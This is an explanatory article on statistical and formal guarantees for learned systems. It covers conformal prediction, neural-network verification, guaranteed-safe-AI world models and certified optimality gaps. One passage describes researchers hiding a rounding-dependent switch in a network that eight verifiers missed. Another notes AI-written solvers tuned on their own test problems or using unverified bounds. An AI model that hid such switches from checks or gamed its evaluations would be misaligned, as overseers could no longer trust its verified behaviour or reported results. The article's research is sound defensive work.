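The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of questions. Suppose a tenth of cases are unusual, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of ordinary cases but only 45% of unusual ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right answer in most of the unusual cases. Calibrating each group separately solves this for groups that somebody has identified in advance. For a 10% error rate, each group needs at least nine calibration cases, because with fewer the method has to include every option. Each group needs hundreds for a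 stable result.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

People often want a single answer but would accept no answer when the system is likely to be wrong. In *selective answering*, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the *selective risk* as the average loss on the questions the system answers. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, this is the share of answers that are wrong.

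Conformal coverage doesn't limit the share of single answers that are wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes coverage from this error rate. Suppose 50 of 100 questions get a set with one option and the other 50 get a set with every option. The full sets always contain the right answer, so if coverage is 90%, all ten misses are among the 50 single answers, and 20% of those are wrong.

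*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction to other losses between 0 and 1 that can only shrink as the sets grow, such as the share of a patient's diagnoses missing from a list. With 99 cases and a 10% target, it chooses the smallest sets for which (total loss + 1)/100 is at most 0.1, so the total loss can be at most 9. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, this permits nine misses, the same as taking the 90th smallest score. But the standard theorem doesn't apply directly to the error rate among the answers a system gives, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes. That rate can rise when a stricter threshold removes correct answers.

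Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, the method calculates an upper limit on the error rate. It stops when this limit exceeds the target and uses the last threshold that passed. A threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target can be chosen only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test by luck, so the method can try many thresholds without the wider margin that reusing a test set normally requires.

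The table shows how this works with invented results, a target of 10% and a confidence of 90%. The Bernstein limit accounts for how much the results vary. The exact limit uses the binomial distribution and works only for right-or-wrong results.

| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Hoeffding limit | Bernstein limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
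| 0.8 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 10.5% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 48 (8%) | 13.0% | 11.9% | 9.6% |

From the same data, the system may answer 400 questions with the Hoeffding limit, 500 with the Bernstein limit and 600 with the exact one. Kotte compared methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. For strict targets, the Hoeffding limit certified 51 of these combinations, the Bernstein limit 72, and a third method based on sequential betting 80. For looser targets, the Hoeffding limit sometimes did better than the Bernstein limit.

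No method can certify a weak model without making it decline many questions. Suppose the model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and declines a share *a*. Even if every declined answer would have been wrong, the error rate among the rest is (μ − *a*)/(1 − *a*). To keep this at or below α, the model must decline a share *a* ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α). In Kotte's tests, one 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news text, so it had to decline at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% target. On a set of factual questions that the smaller models got wrong 80% of the time, the minimum was 78%. Real systems have to decline more, because their confidence doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

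Kotte also reports that thresholds chosen without a guarantee missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, close to the 10% failure rate that the certified method permits. Certification therefore helps mainly by giving people a known limit on the failure rate before they use the system, rather than by lowering that rate.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees require the new cases to resemble the test cases. In the earlier example, the sets had 95% coverage for ordinary cases and 45% for unusual cases, which made up a tenth of the total. If unusual cases come to make up half the total, overall coverage falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

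*Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration case by its kind's new frequency divided by its old one. Here each unusual case would count 5 times (50%/10%) and each ordinary one 0.56 times (50%/90%). The correction assumes that these ratios are known, that the calibration sample includes every kind of case that will occur, and that the relation between questions and right answers has stayed the same. If a change in the law has altered the right answers to legal questions, reweighting the old cases won't help.

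With free text, nobody can list the kinds of question and count them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, instead convert each question into numbers that represent its meaning, and train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. They give more weight to calibration questions that look more like the new ones. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ways of calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, with a target of 90% coverage. With the standard method, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half. Weighting raised every model's median coverage but made the sets somewhat larger.

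The correction doesn't restore the original guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a term that measures how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, but calculating that term requires correct answers from the new subject. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves that its main method reaches the target coverage, but only if a classifier that identifies the type of each case is calibrated across many overlapping groups, which a user would also have to check.

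Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only two settings of eight small language models: *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options, and *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On one difficult benchmark, with a target of 90%, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration. When they didn't match, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

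For example, suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the threshold admits options with at least 25%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The second option drops out of the set, although the ranking is unchanged. A team that can't keep its settings fixed can calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the lowest threshold. This preserves the guarantee for every combination tested, but makes the sets larger.

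Another approach adjusts the threshold during use, as people learn which answers were right. In Kotte's experiments, this cut the share of missed targets from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the model's error rate was above the target, the selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, with or without the adjustment. Part of the reason is that the adjustment counts a declined question as zero error. It therefore limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that answers one question in ten and gets every answer wrong still meets a 10% target.

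## Proving a property of a neural network

A guarantee from test data weakens when new cases stop resembling the test cases. *Verification* avoids this by proving that every input in a stated region, however rare, gives a safe output. The specification defines the region and the set of safe outputs. Such proofs are possible because a neural network is a long formula. Each *neuron* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

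### Working out the bounds by hand

Take a tiny network whose input x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and whose input x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose that y must never fall below 0.1. *Interval analysis* works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so h₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5].
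2. x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 and at most 0.9, so h₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9].
3. y is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Both sums are positive throughout the region, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the true range of y is [0.2, 0.6]. The method is sound because the interval [0, 0.8] contains this range, but the interval is too wide to prove that y is at least 0.1. It is too wide because step 3 subtracts the largest h₁ from the smallest h₂, although the largest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.6 and the smallest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.4.

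Cutting each input range in half gives four smaller regions, and the same three steps give tighter bounds in each.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

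Since y is at least 0.1 in all four, the proof is complete. This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier bounds the output and, wherever the bound is too loose, splits the region and bounds the output again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property on every part, found an input that breaks the property (a *counterexample*), or run out of time.

Choosing the splits well can reduce the number of regions a proof needs. In this example, the lower bound is twice the lowest x₂ minus the width of the x₁ range, so splitting only x₁ in half would have given the same proof with two regions. Splitting x₁ further brings the bound arbitrarily close to 0.2 without reaching it.

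A small colour photograph has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of each would create far too many regions to check. The best verifiers therefore use *linear bound propagation*, which carries formulas in the inputs from step to step instead of numbers. In the example, it would find y = 2x₂, and so the exact range, without splitting any input's range. It approximates only where a ReLU's input z could be positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) is never above the line ¾(z + 1) and never below a line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. The verifier can also treat positive and negative z separately, since ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero. With *k* such neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so some small networks still take very long to verify.

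### What verifiers can handle

A standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. One property is that the network should not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest allowed 116 seconds per problem.

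VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks in its main track and nine in an extended track, covering subjects such as malware, traffic signs and power grids. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for giving up, and lost 150 for a wrong verdict. A tool that guessed would therefore lose points on average unless it was right at least 93.75% of the time. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

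The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 main-track benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows main-track results for the seven tools ranked in 2025 and for Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. The counts of wrong verdicts include counterexamples that a tool claimed but didn't supply.

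| Tool | Score in 2025 (of 1,600) | Wrong in 2025 | Score in 2026 (of 2,400) | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 0 | 2,344 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | | 2,279 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 5 | 1,726 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 0 | 1,814 | 0 |
| CORA | 987 | 2 | 1,056 | 1 |
| NNV | 796 | 0 | 1,150 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740 | 0 | 489 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 55 | 451 | 2 |

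In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

A count of zero wrong verdicts is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. For this reason, a few benchmarks have known answers, including one in which every problem has a counterexample that is hard to find. SobolBox can report that a property holds without proving it. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if those are safe. Its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, so they are plausible performance rather than guarantees. The organisers eventually want to require proofs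 that a separate program can check, so that nobody would have to trust the verifier itself.

The networks in the 2026 benchmarks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Difficulty depends on the input region as well as the network's size. For the largest network, an image classifier, some problems allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. One benchmark uses vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its proposers limited them to at most 76,000 parameters and three layers because such networks are hard to verify.

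Language models are hard to verify because they have billions of parameters and because a useful region of text is hard to describe. One benchmark avoids these problems by using a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies, for example as a medical query or not. The proof covers every set of 30 numbers inside a box drawn around some rewordings of a known sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, and other rewordings of the same sentence could fall outside the box.

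### A probabilistic guarantee for larger networks

*Randomized smoothing* gives up certainty in exchange for working on a classifier of any size. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise on each input value is normal with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the same answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

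R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority answer. R is a straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from working out how much an opponent could shrink the majority by moving the input. Moving the input by a distance *r* moves all its noisy copies with it. The share of copies that get the original answer falls fastest if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move. In that case the share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

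Nobody can try every noisy copy, so *p* has to be estimated from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If all 10,000 sampled copies give the same answer, *p* is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.60. With 100,000 copies, the radius is still only 1.91.

A radius of 1.16 allows little change to an image as a whole. When each colour value runs from 0 to 1, it permits a complete change to one value, but a change spread evenly over 150,528 values can move each by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so a developer who certifies the vote and then deploys the plain classifier to save time has no guarantee. For networks too large for a proof, some entrants in VNN-COMP offer conformal guarantees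 instead.

### When the proof and the computer disagree about arithmetic

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217), so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

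Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The accuracy of another depended on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and software. With the same software on the same graphics processor, it was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

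The researchers ran eight verifiers on their networks. None detected the switch that depended on precision or the hardest of the three that depended on order, although that last switch never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried. The researchers also proved that interval analysis is sound for the deployed network if the analysis uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding as the network. Many deployments can't meet this condition, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run.

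These networks were sabotaged, so they don't show how much rounding matters in ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) investigates this for a kind of certificate that is fast to compute. The certificate uses a number L that limits how quickly the winning class's lead over any other class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is *m* and *m* > Lε, no input change smaller than ε can alter the answer. For example, with a lead of 3, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the certificate holds.

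Murray tested a certifier whose developers had proved it correct for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary networks it issued false certificates, but only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. At the usual values of ε, a search found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a network for small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

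Murray fixes this by requiring *m* > Lε + E, where E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding at any input within distance ε. The new certifier rejected every certificate that had a known counterexample. The share of images with a certificate fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for handwritten digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for colour photographs. Using measurements from a high-precision run of the network raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use for large models, the method certified nothing. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but Murray tested the Python program that issues the certificates without proving it correct.

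Other researchers are also working on this gap. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 verification problems on the C code that runs networks of up to 170,000 parameters, but Murray notes that current tools solve few of them. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses a related danger. Converting a network from one file format to another can change it slightly, so that the proof covers one version and the product runs another. TorchLean uses a single definition of the network for both. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) explores hardware that would compute with real numbers directly, so that the simpler proofs would apply.

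### What robustness around test images leaves open

For image classifiers, the usual property is *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a particular test image don't alter the classifier's answer. Even this is hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify, on ten classes of small colour photographs. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network was correct on 83.5% of the test images and both correct and provably robust on 66.0%. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

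The certificates cover almost no new photographs. A new photograph falls within a certified region only if every one of its 3,072 colour values is within 2/255 of the matching value in a test image, which practically never happens unless the photograph is a copy of that image. The 66.0% figure estimates the share of new images that could be certified, but that estimate is a statistical inference and, like any other, requires exchangeability.

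A system could instead run the check on every new image, which takes a few milliseconds with Murray's method. The certificate would show that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. In one of Murray's tests on particle physics data, the exact-arithmetic check certified 82.9% of cases as robust, but only 62.7% were both robust and correctly classified. In about a fifth of all cases, therefore, the network's answer was provably stable but wrong.

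ACAS Xu has less of this problem because its inputs are five physical quantities. An engineer can use them to describe every situation in which another aircraft is ahead and approaching, including situations nobody has recorded, but has no comparable way to describe every image that shows a stop sign.

### Guarantees about what happens in the world

Even a complete proof about ACAS Xu covers only the advice it gives. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how they move and how pilots respond. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include a world model in their proposal for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, so that the proof can cover the outcomes of a system's actions as well as its outputs.

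"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The levels between include black-box simulators, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none, through human intuition and hand-written rules for narrow properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. Engineers routinely write narrow specifications, such as that a drone stays within a safe area. A rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the situation. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

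Critics have focused on the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules, and that even if they did, accurate enough data would be very hard to obtain. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects more generally that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

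Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee to match. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably works in the model works in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. This guarantee can be weak. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, it is only about 37%. They also suggest modelling people by listing everything they might do, without predicting which they will choose. That makes the model easier to trust, but the system may then have no useful action that is safe whatever people do.

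Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because a guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant consequence and that people can check, while a dangerous system only needs one accurate enough for a single plan to work.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds could accept this and still doubt that formal proofs are worth the extra work. Whether they are probably depends on the application. For a controller in a factory, the assumptions may be few enough to list and measure. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, so a proof that leaves them unchecked adds little.

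ARIA, the British government's research agency, has funded a programme based on these ideas since 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas where failure would have serious consequences, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

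The programme's new plan, from May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Its current director, Ammann, also writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified software, even software on a helicopter, could withstand determined attacks. The new plan starts with software, whose behaviour is far easier to model than that of people or economies, though ARIA doesn't present the change as a concession to the critics. Ammann expects AI to take over much of the search for proofs, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme is due to end in 2027.

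## Bounding how far an answer is from the best possible one

Most learned systems are too large, or their tasks too loosely defined, for a proof that covers every input. For many planning problems, we can instead check each answer a solver gives, regardless of how the solver works. These are problems of *combinatorial optimisation*, where the goal is to find the best of a huge number of combinations, such as the shortest delivery route or the quickest factory schedule. It is easy to add up the length of a proposed route, but judging whether the route is good also requires a *bound*, in this case a length that no route can beat.

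### A bound worked out by hand

Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, and three items worth 30, 20 and 12 weigh 5, 4 and 3 kg. We can bound the value of the best packing by relaxing the problem to allow fractions of items. The best plan is then to pack the items in order of value per kilogram, highest first. The first two weigh 9 kg and are worth 50, and a third of the last one fills the remaining kilogram and adds 4, for a total of 54. Every packing of whole items is also allowed under the relaxed rules, so none can be worth more than 54.

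If a system proposes the first two items, worth 50, the upper bound of 54 guarantees that the answer is at least 50/54, or about 92.6%, of the best possible. Its *optimality gap*, the distance between answer and bound, is under 8%, whether the answer came from a commercial solver, a neural network or a guess. If the system proposes the first and third items, worth 42, the bound guarantees only about 78% of the best. The true figure is 84%, because the best packing is worth 50.

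A reader can check the bound without trusting the software that produced it. Subtracting 4 per kilogram from each item's value leaves 10, 4 and 0. A packing that fits weighs at most 10 kilograms, so the subtracted amounts total at most 40. The remainders total at most 14, so the packing is worth at most 54. Any other rate of zero or more also gives a valid bound. A rate of 5, for example, gives 55. A neural network could therefore suggest the rate, and a bad suggestion would loosen the bound without making it wrong.

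More computation can close the gap. Without the third item, no packing is worth more than 50. With it, 7 kg remain, and the relaxed problem gives an upper bound of 12 + 30 + 10 = 52. Splitting that case on the second item lowers the bound to 12 + 20 + 18 = 50 with that item and 42 without it. No packing can therefore beat 50. This method is called branch and bound, and verifiers use it on neural networks.

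### Average results, worst-case ratios and certified gaps

A developer who calls a solver "near-optimal" may mean that it did well on average in tests, that a theorem limits how bad its answers can be, or that there is a known bound on the error in a particular answer.

Average results are the easiest to obtain. An *independent set* is a group of nodes in a network with no links between them, such as exams that have no students in common and can take place at the same time. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set*, tested a partly learned method on 50 random networks of 500 nodes. The method found sets of 19.20 nodes on average, where the largest possible averaged 19.30. The total shortfall was five nodes, so the method found a largest set in at least 45 of the 50 networks. It took 3.4 seconds per network, and an exact solver took 644. But the average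 doesn't show whether the method's answer for a new network is the largest possible, and it carries over only if the new network is exchangeable with the test networks. A good average is enough for a firm that plans hundreds of similar routes a day and loses little on any one of them.

A *worst-case approximation ratio* is a theorem about an algorithm that covers every problem it could be given. For the bag, one rule is to pack items in order of value per kilogram, highest first, until one doesn't fit, then keep either that packing or the item that didn't fit, whichever is worth more. Together the two are worth at least as much as the fractional bound, so the better one is worth at least half of the best packing (provided that each item fits in the bag by itself). This has to be proved only once, and it adds no computation to each answer. But the ratio is pessimistic, since in the example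 it guarantees only 25 and the rule finds 50. Such a ratio is useful when there is no time to compute a bound, or when new problems may be very different from the old ones.

A certified gap applies to one answer to one problem, and computing it can take far longer than finding the answer. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so his was at most 69 units, or 0.008%, longer than the shortest possible. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. A certified gap is most useful for a single expensive decision, such as where to build a warehouse. It also shows when to stop computing; a haulier, for example, would have had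 no reason to pay for the last eleven months of work on the Swedish tour.

A tour proves that a tour of its length exists, but nobody knows a way to prove as briefly, for all such problems, that no shorter tour exists. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a central problem in this area. As Eurasia Review notes, these algorithms don't settle whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved efficiently.

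### How learned solvers compare with classical ones

In 2022, researchers at Amazon reported that a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a network, matched or beat existing solvers on problems with up to millions of variables. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared it with a simple greedy method for finding large independent sets, which are sets of nodes with no links between them. The greedy method repeatedly takes the node with the fewest remaining links and deletes its neighbours. On random networks where every node has five links, it found sets 6% larger than the neural network did, and on networks of a million nodes it was more than 10,000 times as fast.

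Mathematicians had already proved upper bounds for large random networks of this kind, so the comparison also showed the most that any method could still improve. When every node has three links, the best classical method that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cite reached 98.7% of the bound, so no method could beat it by more than about 1.3%.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), who developed the neural network, objected in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks* that greedy methods are expected to do well on such sparse networks and that real networks have more structure. With a different design and setting, their method reached about 94.7% of the bound on networks with three links per node, matching the greedy method, but it still fell slightly short on those with five. This answered the criticism of one particular design, but it didn't put learned solvers ahead of the best classical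 ones.

Later tests used newer learned solvers and mostly reached the same result. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) trained several on the same kinds of network used in the tests, which should favour learning. On random networks with 1,000 nodes and about 100 links each, the classical solver ReduMIS found 66.6 nodes on average, the greedy method found 60.6, and the learned solvers found between 55.4 and 63.9. ReduMIS ran on a single processor thread, while the learned solvers needed powerful graphics processors. On most of the denser random networks, one learned solver chose the node with the fewest links more than 85% of the time, so it had learned something close to the greedy rule.

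The gap between learned and classical solvers grows with problem size. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The training problems had at most 256 variables. On test problems of the same sizes with four variables per condition, the better of the learned solvers solved 67% of the problems known to have a solution, and the best classical method solved 95%. With 1,024 variables, the learned solvers did worse, while the classical methods performed about the same.

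*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 learned or AI-written solvers with the best classical ones on eight kinds of problem. It measured each solver's gap from the best known answer, so even a gap of zero doesn't prove that an answer is optimal. One learned route planner had a reported gap of 0.72% on a standard set of artificial routes. Its average gap was 10% on established benchmark routes of 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and 77% on routes of 10,000 to 10 million cities, where each failure to return a route counted as 100%. The classical planner LKH-3 had gaps of 0.03% and 2.9% on those last two sets.

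A firm may not need a solver that works everywhere. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, drew both training and test routes from one fixed map, as when a courier's customers all live in the same city. Under those conditions, learned solvers came closer to matching the specialised classical ones.

Chen and Li's method is a partial exception to the pattern. It uses learning to shrink a network and then searches the smaller version. They trained it on random networks with 100 or 300 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had a 35% chance of being linked. The table gives the average size of the sets it found in other networks.

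| Test networks | Learned shrinking plus search | ReduMIS |
|---|---|---|
| 500 nodes, same density | 19.20 | 19.12 |
| 2,000 nodes, same density | 23.32 | 23.14 |
| 500 nodes, 5% chance of a link | 90.20 | 91.56 |
| 1,000 nodes, a few of them highly connected | 39.64 | 39.16 |

The method therefore worked on larger and differently structured networks but not on very sparse ones. The two results are compatible because Chen and Li limited ReduMIS's search time to match their own method's, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed it up to 24 hours. Learned guidance can help when time is short.

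Some classical methods offer no guarantee. ReduMIS and LKH-3, for example, are *heuristics*, which search for good answers without computing a bound. Of the three solvers that *Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (2025) uses as baselines for independent sets, only the commercial solver Gurobi checks whether its answer is optimal.

### Using learning without losing the bound

A learned component can speed up a solver without weakening its guarantee if it only makes suggestions. KaMIS, the software package that includes ReduMIS, simplifies a network using rules, some of which are slow to test. A newer version, described in *Reducibility of native weighted graphs on Rydberg Arrays* (2026), uses a neural network to predict where a slow rule will apply and tests the rule only there. A wrong prediction wastes time or misses a simplification, but it doesn't make the solver apply a rule where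 it isn't valid. *UniHetCO* (2026) gives a neural network's output to Gurobi as a starting point. This improved the answers Gurobi found within 0.2 seconds, and Gurobi still computes its own bound.

The benefit of learned guidance depends on the solver. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it cut the average gap of SCIP, a non-commercial solver, from 6.5% to 3.2% on the easier warehouse-location problems. Gurobi solved the same problems exactly without guidance.

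Language models can also write the solver. In Feng and colleagues' tests, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, narrowly beat the best classical solver on two of the 16 test sets. On the routes of 10,000 to 10 million cities, however, such programs had average gaps of 32% to 38%. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes an AI-written solver for logical problems. It beat the 2024 and 2025 competition winners on the 2024 problems, but it had been improved using feedback from those same problems, so its margin is probably inflated.

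AI-written code is riskier when it computes the bound as well as the answer. If a faulty program gave a bound of 44 for the bag, an answer of 42 would appear to be within 5% of the best. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested three language models and found that their programs tended to go wrong where the model had replaced a solver's own methods with unverified bounds or other shortcuts. It recommends using the model mainly to state the problem for an established solver. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) verifies every schedule from its AI-written programs with an independent checker and validates the new lower bounds with two solvers.

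### Following a prediction while limiting the damage

Certifying a gap requires knowing the whole problem in advance, but many decisions have to be made before all the facts are known. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. A company choosing between renting cloud servers on demand and reserving them for a year has much the same problem. If the skier knew the length of the season, the lowest possible cost would be the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller. A rule's *competitive ratio* is the most it can cost as a multiple of that optimum.

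Without a prediction, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199, just under twice the optimum. Now suppose a learned model predicts the length of the season. A skier who follows it blindly buys on the first day if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise always rents. This is optimal if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

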